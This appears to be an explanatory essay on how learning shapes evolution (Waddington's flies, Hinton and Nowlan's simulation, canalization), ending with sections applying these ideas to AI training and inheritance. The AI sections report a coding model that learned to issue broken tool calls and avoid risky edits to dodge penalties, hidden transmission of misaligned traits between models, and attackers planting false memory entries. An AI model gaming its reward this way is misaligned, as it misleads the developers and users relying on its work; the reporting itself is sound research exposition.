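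Waddington then heated the pupae in every generation and kept two lines, one bred only from flies with the defect and the other only from flies without it. From the fifth generation on, he heated all pupae at 21 to 23 hours old, when the shock was most effective.

| Generation | Defect after heating, line bred from affected flies | Defect after heating, line bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
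| Start | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Waddington could not explain why the defect became more common again in the second line after generation 16. In the first line, he also examined unheated flies in each generation. The defect first appeared in a few of them in generation 14, and by generation 16, 1 to 2 percent had it. He mated the affected flies with each other and continued selecting among their descendants. Without heat shock, 67 to 95 percent of flies in the four resulting lines had the defect at 25°C, and 99 to 100 percent had it at 18°C.

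The likely explanation is that a fly loses the vein only if its susceptibility reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 points, each of many gene variants adds one point, and the heat shock adds four. If flies in the original strain have between 3 and 8 points, none has the defect at normal temperatures, but those with at least 6 develop it when heated. Breeding from these flies brings more of the variants together in each generation, until some flies reach 10 points without the heat. Waddington's crosses fit this account because they showed that several genes on different chromosomes contributed to the defect.

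Waddington saw no need to assume new mutations, since selection had worked from the first generation and many genes were involved. Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated the procedure and sequenced the flies' DNA. According to Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, they found that new mutations can also drive the process. Whether the genetic variants are old or new, selection makes them more common, and the flies don't inherit the effects of the heat itself.

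The experiment is good evidence that a triggered trait can become innate, but the selection was artificial and very strong. Waddington chose the defect arbitrarily and had no reason to think it helped flies survive heat. The high percentages came from a second stage, in which he selected unheated flies that already had the defect. When he selected only for the response to heat, 1 to 2 percent of unheated flies had the defect after 16 generations.

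### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, gave the Baldwin effect its best-known demonstration. They simulated organisms with a small neural network of 20 possible connections. The network was useful only if all 20 were set correctly. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation, which works as follows:

1. Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene has a 25 percent chance of being right, a 25 percent chance of being wrong and a 50 percent chance of being learnable.
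2. During its life, each organism makes up to 1,000 guesses. Each guess sets all of its learnable connections at random. If all 20 connections are then right, the organism stops and keeps them. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed.
3. Fitness is 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials left when the organism succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with every connection right has a fitness of 20.
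4. The computer chooses parents in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring combines stretches of genes from two parents. It inherits its parents' learnable genes as they were, without what the parents learned. There is no mutation.

Without learning, all but one of the million or so possible combinations have a fitness of 1. An organism with 19 right connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor any combination over another until the perfect one turns up by chance. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack.

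Learning changes this, because an organism with no wrong genes can find the rest of the solution by guessing during its life. With k learnable genes, each guess has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being correct. The table shows the chance of success and average fitness for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

| Learnable genes | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
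| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.2 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |

Learning creates a slope around the isolated fitness peak. An organism with ten learnable genes has about two and a half times the fitness of one with twelve, although neither is born with the solution. Selection can therefore favor some of the correct genes before any organism has all of them.

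In the first generation, only about three organisms in 1,000 have no wrong genes (0.75²⁰ is about 0.003). The descendants of those that succeed soon take over the population. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong genes are gone by about generation 20. By then about 55 percent of genes are right and 45 percent are learnable, and these shares don't appear to change afterwards.

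Hinton and Nowlan attribute the remaining learnable genes to weak selection. An organism with only a few learnable genes finds the solution almost immediately, so it gains little from being born with one more gene already correct. In the table, going from five learnable genes to one raises fitness by only 3 percent.

This can't be the full explanation, though. If 45 percent of 20 genes are learnable, a typical organism has nine, which gives an average fitness of about 11.65. *How to Shift Bias* reports a similar average for the original simulation, about 11.6 after 50 generations. With eight learnable genes instead of nine, fitness would be 31 percent higher, which is a large advantage. The lack of mutation is probably the other reason. When the descendants of a few early successes take over, the population loses the right version of some genes and can't regain it. The simulation therefore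 shows a learned solution becoming partly innate, and the process might go further with mutation.

### How much the learning helped

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the right connections never change. They stress that their argument is separate from the usual one, in which learning is useful because the environment is unpredictable. Here learning helps evolution find a solution that would be just as good if it were innate.

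They reported that the simulated population never solved the problem without learning, and thought this was because mating would break up the right combination faster than selection could spread it. Santos and colleagues showed that this explanation is wrong. An organism with all 20 connections right is 20 times as likely as any other to be chosen for each mating. If it mates with a random partner, about one offspring in 19 inherits the complete combination. Twenty matings therefore produce slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, so the combination spreads once it exists.

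In their own simulations, 1,000 organisms that could not learn evolved the solution within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. A non-learning population of about 10,000 was almost certain to evolve it eventually. With 100,000 non-learners it took 28 generations on average, about as fast as 1,000 organisms with 1,000 guesses each. By this comparison, one more organism helps about as much as ten learning trials, whereas Hinton and Nowlan had said that a single trial could be almost as helpful as a new organism.

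The benefit also depends on matching the number of trials to the difficulty of the problem. Belew points out that with 20 genes, half of them learnable, there are 1,024 combinations to try, so 1,000 guesses are about enough. According to Santos and colleagues, with 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even an arbitrarily large population would need more than 1,000 generations.

The organisms in Hinton and Nowlan's model learn by random guessing, a poor method that Belew treats as a lower limit on what a real learner could do. But they must also be able to recognize the right answer when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that this ability would have to evolve first. They also say that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would have difficulty without learning. If small genetic improvements usually bring small benefits, selection can accumulate them without help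 from learning.

### How learning can hide genetic differences

Learning can slow evolution on such a slope. Papaj (1994) modeled insects adapting to an environment with only one species of host plant. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) analyzes a version of this model. Each insect is born with a response to the plant between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and improves with each encounter. Its fitness is 1 minus the square of its average distance from the best response.

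Without learning, two insects born with responses of 0.2 and 0.6 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.84, so the second leaves more than twice as many offspring. If both learn over 100 encounters, at a rate that reduces their average distance from the best response to about a sixth of what it was at birth, their fitnesses rise to about 0.98 and 0.996. The second insect's advantage shrinks to about 1 percent, so selection barely favors its genes over the first's.

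In Mayley's account, the hiding effect occurs when learning lets animals with poor inherited responses catch up, which protects the genes behind those responses. This protection is weaker when learning itself reduces fitness, because an animal that starts further from the right behavior has to learn more and so loses more fitness. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* notes that learned skills are more likely to become innate when learning reduces fitness substantially, and may never become innate if the reduction is small enough. The fitness lost to learning also explains why an instinct would spread among animals that can already learn, which is the question raised by Baldwin's thumb example.

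In 2000, Ancel criticized the idea that learning generally speeds up evolution, which she called the Baldwin expediting effect. If learning partly separates behavior from genes, selection on behavior has less effect on genes. According to Mery and Kawecki, learning can speed up or slow down evolution in both Ancel's and Mayley's models, depending on what they assume about fitness and the limits of learning. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is unusual because almost every organism has the same fitness without learning, so there are few differences for learning to hide.

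### When learning speeds evolution up

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007), in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection*, set out to predict which outcome to expect. Their criterion uses the gain from learning, which is the proportion by which learning raises the fitness of a genotype:

g(x) = fitness of genotype x with learning / fitness of genotype x without learning

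Learning speeds evolution up if g is larger for genotypes nearer the optimum, slows it down if g is smaller for them, and doesn't change its speed if g is the same for all genotypes.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two genotypes. Without learning, the one further from the optimum leaves 2 offspring and the nearer one leaves 3. The table compares this with two kinds of learning.

| | Offspring of further genotype | Offspring of nearer genotype | Nearer genotype's share of next generation |
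|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Learning that speeds evolution | 2.2 (gain 1.1) | 4.5 (gain 1.5) | 67% |
| Learning that slows evolution | 4 (gain 2) | 4.5 (gain 1.5) | 53% |

The nearer genotype benefits equally from both kinds of learning. The result depends on how much its rival benefits.

The gains from learning have to be compared as proportions. If learning raised the genotype further from the optimum from 2 offspring to 3 and the nearer one from 3 to 4.2, the nearer genotype would gain more offspring, but its share would still fall from 60 to 58 percent. Paenke and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation where learning moved every animal the same distance toward the optimum. Learning slowed evolution even where fitness rose more and more steeply, so that better genotypes gained more in absolute terms. When better genotypes also learned more, evolution was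 faster at first and slower later.

The criterion also helps explain a conflicting result in *How learning can change the course of evolution*. In that simulation, an inherited aptitude evolved faster in learners than in non-learners when the learners could learn only which actions to take, but more slowly when they could also learn to perform those actions better. Learned skill can probably make up for a lack of inherited aptitude, while choosing better actions may be most helpful to agents that are already good at them.

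The 2009 paper proves the criterion for any distribution of genotypes, as long as the whole population is on one slope and the gain either rises or falls all the way along it. The prediction is exact for a single generation and approximate after that. It doesn't cover how long a population takes to cross a valley of low fitness between two peaks. Paenke and colleagues suggest that hiding could even help a population cross, because weaker selection toward a lower peak makes that peak easier to leave.

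### Orange and pineapple

Mery and Kawecki also tested whether learning changes the evolution of an innate preference, using the experiment in which the right choice stayed constant and fruit flies evolved better learning. At the start, the flies laid 58 percent of their eggs on orange jelly and 42 percent on pineapple. The researchers then selected some populations for laying on orange and others for laying on pineapple. Half of each group first had quinine training, as in the experiment with alternating fruits, so the flies could learn to avoid the fruit their population was not selected for.

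After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the flies' preferences without quinine. The percentages are the share of eggs laid on the fruit that selection had favored.

| Right fruit | At the start | Evolved without a chance to learn | Evolved with a chance to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning helped the innate preference for pineapple evolve and hindered the evolution of the preference for orange. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki calls this the first direct evidence that learning can both accelerate and slow genetic evolution. By generation 46, insecticide poisoning had killed many of the populations. The differences were still in the same directions, but the pineapple difference was no longer statistically significant in the main test.

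By the gain criterion, learning must have helped flies with a stronger innate preference for the right fruit more than it helped other flies in the pineapple populations, and less in the orange populations. Paenke and colleagues suggest that learning changes behavior most in flies with intermediate preferences. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely samples the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little room to improve. The pineapple populations started below the middle of this range of preferences and the orange populations started above it. A simulation reproduced the pattern, but the researchers had chosen its gain function to fit their idea, so it isn't an independent test.

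Other explanations are possible. Female fruit flies like to lay eggs where others have laid them, so a fly with an innate preference for pineapple might have followed the majority to orange. Learning would have weakened that majority, allowing the innate preference to affect where the fly laid. Quinine might also have reduced the number or quality of eggs from flies that tasted it, although Mery and Kawecki saw no sign of this.

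Flies in the pineapple populations had been trained to avoid orange as the populations evolved. In tests, however, this training had no detectable effect on where the flies laid by the time of day when the researchers collected eggs for breeding. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the effect may have been stronger in earlier generations, or that only a few flies learned. If those few also had the strongest innate preference for pineapple, learning could have amplified selection without noticeably changing the average choice.

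## When learned behavior is passed on to the next generation

A fruit fly that learns to avoid orange jelly does not pass the lesson on to its larvae. AI developers can pass on what an older model learned by training a new model on records of what the older one did, or by giving it the older one's notes. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) calls AI agents "Lamarckian machines" and contrasts them with a blacksmith, whose children don't inherit the muscle he builds through work.

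*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can inherit memories without recombination or dilution. A child gets half of each parent's genes, but an agent can receive its predecessor's whole memory, which may include private details about earlier users or false entries that an attacker planted.

### How one model's experience reaches the next

Developers can train directly on records of use, as the company Cursor does with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs tests to check that the new version hasn't become worse, and releases it. In a comparison on real users, the rate at which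 Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent.

Records of one model's conversations can also train a different model. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on 14,000 conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4. For each logged answer, they calculated how probable the smaller model found each word, both before and after it saw the user's next message. Training then made the model less likely to produce the words that had become less probable after it saw that message. If the user had complained, "I said YES or NO only," for example, the model became less likely to produce the extra words. One model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent on a benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on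 a set of hard prompts.

Another method, context distillation, makes the effects of in-context learning permanent. The teacher is a model with helpful text in its input, and the student is the same model without that text. Training moves the student's answers toward the teacher's until the student behaves as if it had read the text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with answers the student generates, so the student learns to correct its own mistakes.

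Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, repeated the process over several rounds of use. In one test, a small model played a grid game without being told the rules and won 7.3 percent of the time. It won 23.8 percent with its own notes on earlier games in its context, and 31.1 percent without the notes after distillation. When the notes came from a larger model in the same family, it won only 22.7 percent after distillation. In another game, distilling raw records of play hardly helped, while distilling lessons drawn from such records nearly tripled the success rate.

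Developers can also pass on memory files without changing the weights. When they replace the model behind an agent, the new model reads memory that the old one wrote (*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, 2026). Rewriting the notes for the new model may be impossible if the original evidence is gone. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports transferring a memory developed on one model to others without changing it. On a simulated retail help desk, Claude Opus 5 gained 15.6 points and the smallest model 13.4, but three models of intermediate size showed no measurable gain. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that in coding agents, general insights carry over to new tasks better than step-by-step records, which are full of distracting detail.

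A model trained on another model's output may inherit traits its developers did not intend to pass on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to write insecure code, the second model gave misaligned answers, some of them violent, about 10 percent of the time. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same or closely matched base models, so a successor built from scratch should be mostly unaffected.

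Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models only when they trained a small add-on to the weights (a method called LoRA). It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it usually weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed between training and testing. But Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far LoRA explains those results.

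### How much faster inherited learning is

Lo and Zhao calculate how much inherited learning speeds up adaptation. They use the match-or-die setting from bet-hedging theory, with two possible actions. The first action is right with probability p, and a lineage inherits a probability f of choosing it. By probability matching, the lineage grows fastest when f = p. Its growth regret is the logarithmic growth it loses per generation by having any other f:

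R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how poorly one approximates the other. If p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8 percent less per generation than it could. At f = 0.5, which is half as far from the optimum, the regret is 0.020, about a quarter as much, because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance.

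In their main example, the optimum moves once, from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new optimal behavior, and the rest still have f = 0.4. Lo and Zhao compare three mechanisms:

- **Selection alone.** Neither lineage changes its behavior. The adapted lineage has a growth advantage Δ, equal to the other's regret of 0.081, and slowly replaces it.
- **Selection with inherited learning.** The maladapted lineage also closes a fraction λ of its remaining gap in each generation and passes the improvement on. In the example, λ = 0.1.
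- **Agent-directed search.** Before learning, the maladapted lineage generates n variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ, and an evaluator keeps the best. In the example, n = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

The table shows how fast the population's regret falls in the long run and how many generations the regret takes, on average, to fall to a given fraction of its initial value.

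| | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | To 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.16 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

G is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Each rate has a factor of 2 because regret is proportional to the square of the gap. To cut regret to 1 percent of its starting value, a lineage therefore has to close 90 percent of the gap. This takes 22 generations if it closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation.

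Under selection alone, most of the 145 generations pass before the adapted lineage becomes common. With an advantage of 0.081, it needs about 114 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population, and would need about 170 if it started at one in a million. Once it is common, selection is not much slower than learning. Reducing regret from 1 percent of its initial value to 0.1 percent takes 15 generations by selection and 11 by learning.

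Learning removes the wait because the majority can improve without being replaced. It also weakens selection, since the adapted lineage loses its advantage as the others catch up. In the example, its share would rise only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5 in 10,000 and then stay there. This resembles the hiding effect, except that the descendants start with the improved behavior instead of having to learn it again.

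Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate if −2 log(1 − λ) is greater than 2Δ, which is the same as

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

The threshold in the example is 0.078, but it applies to the long run and doesn't determine who reaches a given target first. A lineage with λ = 0.05 falls below the threshold, yet it would cut regret to 1 percent in about 45 generations because it doesn't have to wait. At λ = 0.01, Lo and Zhao's simulations took 223 generations, longer than selection alone.

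Each additional variant speeds up adaptation, but by less than the one before. Generating ten variants instead of one shortens the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, and even an unlimited number could close at most half the gap in one search. The benefit grows without limit only if a variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), because G is then 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

### When the evaluator has the wrong target

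So far the evaluator has favored the best behavior, but Lo and Zhao also consider one that favors a different behavior. Suppose the true optimum is 0.6 but search and learning both target 0.55. Measured against 0.55, regret falls exactly as fast as with a correct evaluator, so a developer who looks only at this measure sees steady progress. The true regret levels off at about 0.005, and adding more variants only brings the lineage to 0.55 sooner.

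Selection still acts on real offspring, so the rare lineage that kept to 0.6 eventually takes over. But its advantage is now only 0.005 per generation, and it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population. The closer the wrong target is to the right one, the less harm it does and the longer it lasts. The correction also depends on some lineage never having adopted the evaluator's target, and a company that trains all its models against the same evaluator may have no such lineage.

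Cursor used to discard invalid tool calls, such as broken commands to read a file, from the data it used to train Composer. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since these never led to a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed how they calculated the reward. Lo and Zhao's model doesn't include this kind of correction, because its evaluator never changes. People can correct a bad target far faster than selection can, if they notice it. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to notice, since they want their work done, but this helps only with failures that users can see.

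### How well the assumptions hold

Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves behavior toward the evaluator's target in every generation. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested whether repeated learning from use improves a model. He gave small language models 30 tasks a day for simulated users, and each night trained them on the attempts a judge had accepted. He did 127 such runs, some lasting a simulated year. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In another condition, a separate model judged each attempt by the user's reaction, but it counted polite resignation as approval, and three of five runs collapsed.

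For two weeks, an improved judge kept four of five runs close to those trained on true outcomes. Those four then declined too, apparently because they had too few lessons, though the lessons were still mostly correct. In customer-service tasks, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked, 80 percent of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Commercial models are far larger than the ones Kongsilp used and may judge better, but thanks from a customer who doesn't know the outcome are no more informative to a larger model.

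The assumption that λ is constant is also doubtful. It implies that a lineage takes its largest steps when it is furthest from the optimum. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation on a student's own answers became much less effective as the student's initial accuracy fell, and barely helped on problems where all its attempts had failed. Learning may therefore be slowest far from the optimum, where the model predicts the greatest savings over selection.

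When inheriting learned behavior helps, the benefit may not come only from learning which actions work. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) simulated creatures that could rest, harvest or divide and that passed some of what they had learned to their offspring. With learned changes, the population filled its world in all 20 runs. With random changes of the same size, spread over every possible situation, it did so in at most two runs. When the random changes were limited to situations the parent had learned about, it did so in 18 of 20 runs, but took about three times as long on average. In this simulation, much of the benefit came from changing behavior in the right situations, and learning the right action mainly added speed.

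Learning in Lo and Zhao's model also never reduces growth. They include computing costs when they work out how many variants an agent should generate, but these don't affect how fast its lineage grows. Better learning did have drawbacks in fruit flies, and AI models can lose abilities when they learn: Dong and colleagues found that distilling from the teacher's answers instead of the student's made a model worse at following unrelated instructions. Even a small reduction in growth would change the result. The target in the example, one percent of the initial regret, is 0.0008, so learners would never reach it if learning lowered growth by 0.001 per generation. The population would have to wait for the adapted lineage after all, assuming that learning doesn't reduce that lineage's growth.

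The last assumption is that the environment changes once and then stays the same. If the optimum instead alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 every generation, a lineage fixed at 0.5 has a regret of 0.020, and one that learns at λ = 0.1 does slightly worse, at 0.022. Fast learning, which helps after a single shift, is a disadvantage here. A lineage with λ = 0.9 has a regret of 0.067 because its offspring inherit behavior that suits the wrong state.

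de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, found the same thing in simulated soft robots. When the terrain became rugged in a different way each generation, robots that inherited their parents' learned movements did better than robots that inherited only the parents' initial settings, since walking well on one rough surface helps on another. When the robots had to move left in one generation and right in the next, inheriting learned movements was a disadvantage. The researchers then added a sensor that indicated the required direction. Inherited learning became advantageous again, and the learning method that had done worst without the sensor did best with it. Over the generations, these robots had come to inherit a way of moving in whichever direction the sensor indicated.

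## Canalization, evolvability and built-in prohibitions

A trait that resists change keeps its benefits despite accidents, but it may also persist after conditions have changed. Biologists have discussed this trade-off since the 1940s, when Waddington proposed that natural selection canalizes development, so that an animal's organs turn out roughly normal despite small abnormalities in its genes or surroundings. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they decide whether a model should learn a rule of conduct or have it built in.

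### Canalization and plasticity

Canalization is the tendency of a trait to come out the same despite disturbance. Environmental canalization protects the trait against outside disturbances, such as a cold night or a missed meal, and mutational canalization, or mutational robustness, against changes in the genes.

Canalization differs from a lack of plasticity. Suppose one water-flea genotype grows a 200-micrometer spine in safe water and an 800-micrometer spine among predators, and individuals rarely differ from these lengths by more than 10 micrometers, even when temperatures vary or they carry minor mutations. This genotype is plastic in response to predators but well canalized against temperature changes and minor mutations. Another genotype's spines average 500 micrometers at every level of predator chemicals, but individual spines range from 300 to 700 micrometers because small accidents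 and mutations easily alter their development. This genotype has a flat reaction norm, but its spine length is poorly canalized.

The two kinds of canalization often occur together. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* compared yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Losing a gene generally had similar effects on a strain's resistance to mutations, environmental change and random variation. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* discusses the related hypothesis that selection for coping with a variable environment could produce resistance to mutations as a side benefit. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* describes a rival view, in which robustness follows from how biological networks are built and may not require selection at all. Most proteins interact with only a few others, so losing one often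 does little harm.

### Hidden variation

Evolvability is the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation. Canalization seems to reduce it, because selection can do little to change a trait that mutations rarely affect. But selection also doesn't remove mutations that have no effect, so a canalized population can accumulate them. Biologists call these mutations cryptic, or hidden, genetic variation if they can affect the trait under other conditions.

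Waddington's heat-shocked flies had hidden variation in the genes that made them susceptible to heat. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes his later report that genetic assimilation failed when he started from inbred lines, which have little genetic variation to expose.

The protein Hsp90 hides genetic variation in many traits. It supports other proteins that carry signals during development. If a mutation or drug impairs it, fruit flies develop abnormalities in almost any part of the adult body, and a fly's genetic background affects which ones appear. When experimenters bred from abnormal flies, the abnormalities soon appeared even in flies with working Hsp90. High temperatures can also weaken this effect, so stress may expose hidden variation when a population needs new traits.

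These experiments show that populations store variation, but they leave open how much of it is useful, because the exposed traits were abnormalities that the experimenters chose to breed from. Hidden genetic variation is only part of the explanation. In *Evidence for an epigenetic mechanism by which Hsp90 acts as a capacitor*, Sollars, Lu and colleagues (2003) found that flies inherited an abnormal eye trait through changes in how their cells package DNA, and that the trait persisted after Hsp90 function returned.

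### When robustness helps

Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, argued that the conflict disappears if we distinguish a genotype's robustness from a phenotype's. He studied RNA, a chain of chemical letters that folds into a structure. The sequence of letters is the genotype and the structure is the phenotype. Because there are four possible letters, a sequence of 30 has 90 neighbors that differ from it by one letter, and a computer can predict how each folds.

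The more neighbors a single sequence has that share its structure, the fewer new structures it can reach with one mutation. But the structures that best resist mutation tend to be those that very many sequences can produce, and these sequences have different neighbors. A population can spread through these sequences while keeping its structure, and so come within one mutation of many new structures.

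Wagner tested this in simulated populations of 500 sequences. Some populations had a structure that about one in 1,000 sequences produces, and others had one that only about one in a million produces. In each generation he mutated every sequence and replaced those that had lost the structure with copies of those that had kept it. After ten generations, populations with the common structure could reach an average of 2,118 other structures by a single mutation, while those with the rare structure could reach 874. But when Wagner searched for a particular structure by random mutation, the robustness of the starting structure made no detectable difference to how easily he found it. A typical search passed through 63 structures, so the starting structure soon stopped mattering.

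In *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (2010), Draghi, Parsons and colleagues worked out when robustness speeds adaptation to a new environment. In their model, a fraction q of mutations have no effect on the phenotype, so q measures robustness. The other mutations change the phenotype to one of the K alternatives that the genotype can reach, out of P possible alternatives. A mutation that doesn't change the phenotype still gives the genotype a new set of K alternatives. The environment then changes so that one of the P phenotypes becomes the best.

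A genotype is adaptable if that phenotype is among its K alternatives, which has a probability of K/P. Robustness has two opposing effects:

- New adaptable individuals arise at a rate proportional to qK/P, which rises with robustness.
- Each adaptable individual produces the needed phenotype at a rate proportional to (1 − q)/K, which falls with robustness.

Suppose K = 5 and P = 100. A population with only one genotype has a 5 percent chance of being adaptable. If it has accumulated 20 genotypes with independent sets of alternatives, the chance that at least one is adaptable is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. But if robustness is nearly complete, adaptable individuals almost never produce the new phenotype. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness.

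This holds only if K is smaller than P. If every genotype can already reach every phenotype, mutations without effect give access to no new phenotypes, so robustness always slows adaptation. Large populations and high mutation rates also bring the result closer to the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation. Draghi and colleagues estimated that for RNA sequences of 40 letters, K is about 19 and P is more than 60,000, so the condition is easily met.

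Some experiments support the idea that robustness can help populations adapt. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* reports that robust virus populations evolved heat tolerance more readily than less robust ones. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes yellow fluorescent proteins that became more robust under strong selection and then evolved a new color faster. However, Draghi and colleagues note that comparing only high and low robustness can't reveal whether evolvability peaks somewhere in between.

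### Selection without foresight

Natural selection can't favor a trait for benefits that come only later, so even if robustness and other sources of evolvability turn out to be useful, that doesn't mean they evolved for that reason.

Evolvability can be a by-product of selection for something else. Wagner (2022) suggests that traits that increase it may spread because they have immediate benefits. It can also result from population size. In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) evolved the same kind of protein in populations that differed in size but had the same selection pressure and mutation rate. Proteins from the larger population became more robust to mutation, although nothing in the experiment rewarded future adaptation.

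Draghi and Wagner (2008; Günter Wagner, not the author of the RNA work) respond directly to the objection. If environments recur, a lineage's past contains information about its future, and selection can act on that past. Whether selection favors evolvability then depends on how well past environments predict future ones, which researchers can measure.

Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, created such a recurring environment for the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat on the surface of its liquid, while the other makes none and thrives once a mat exists. Lineages had to keep switching between the forms by mutation, because after each period of growth the researchers started the next culture from a single colony of the other form. If they found none, they declared the lineage extinct and replaced it with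 a surviving one. They ran four groups of eight lineages.

One group died out. In two others, the successful lineages had lost genes for repairing DNA, which raised their mutation rate across the genome at least 300-fold. In the fourth group, a lineage evolved a mutation hot spot in a single gene. Cells sometimes copied a seven-letter DNA sequence in this gene twice by mistake. Because cells read genes three letters at a time, the extra copy disabled the gene, and losing it made the gene work again. Each further copy made such mistakes more likely, until the gene mutated about 10,000 times as often as in the ancestor. Extinctions fell from 26 to 10 percent per switch.

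None of this required foresight. Each mutation that switched the form was useful when it arose. Some of these mutations also made the gene more active, which happened to make copying errors more common. Lineages with the hot spot then replaced lineages that had switched in ways they could not easily reverse.

The researchers next gave 32 lineages only a day for each switch, in much smaller populations. Lineages that made the first switch by losing their extra copy could not switch back in time and died out. The survivors had gained copies instead, and by the end they averaged eight extra copies.

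The hot spot evolved in only one of four groups, and Barnett and colleagues call their strict replacement of failed lineages contrived. They expect similar conditions in disease-causing bacteria, which repeatedly face immune systems and do have such hot spots. Simulations also support the role of recurrence. According to ScienceAlert's *New Evidence Reveals Evolution Itself May Actually Be Evolving*, digital populations that alternated between environments evolved genotypes that let single mutations switch them between the traits they needed.

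### Learned rules and prohibitions in AI

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, analyze a related trade-off in AI agents. Their agent sometimes has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, a user may urgently ask for a document that the assistant should not share. The agent can either learn from experience which choice people reward, which the researchers call socialization, or have a built-in prohibition that experience cannot change.

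The learner counts outcomes separately for each kind of situation. Its probability of choosing the task is

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

where n is the number of times it has met the situation and k is the number of times completing the task was the rewarded choice. The constants α and β are its prior, which works like imaginary experience from before training. A larger β makes the agent start out more inclined to follow the rule and makes real experience change it more slowly.

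Suppose α = β = 1, and people have rewarded the assistant for withholding the document 100 times out of 100. Its probability of sharing the document is now 1/102, or about 1 percent. A developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. After n exposures, the probability is (1 + n)/(102 + n), which reaches one half when n = 100. If people had rewarded withholding 1,000 times, reaching one half would take 1,000 exposures. The task-only training needed to undo the earlier socialization therefore grows in proportion to the number of times people rewarded withholding.

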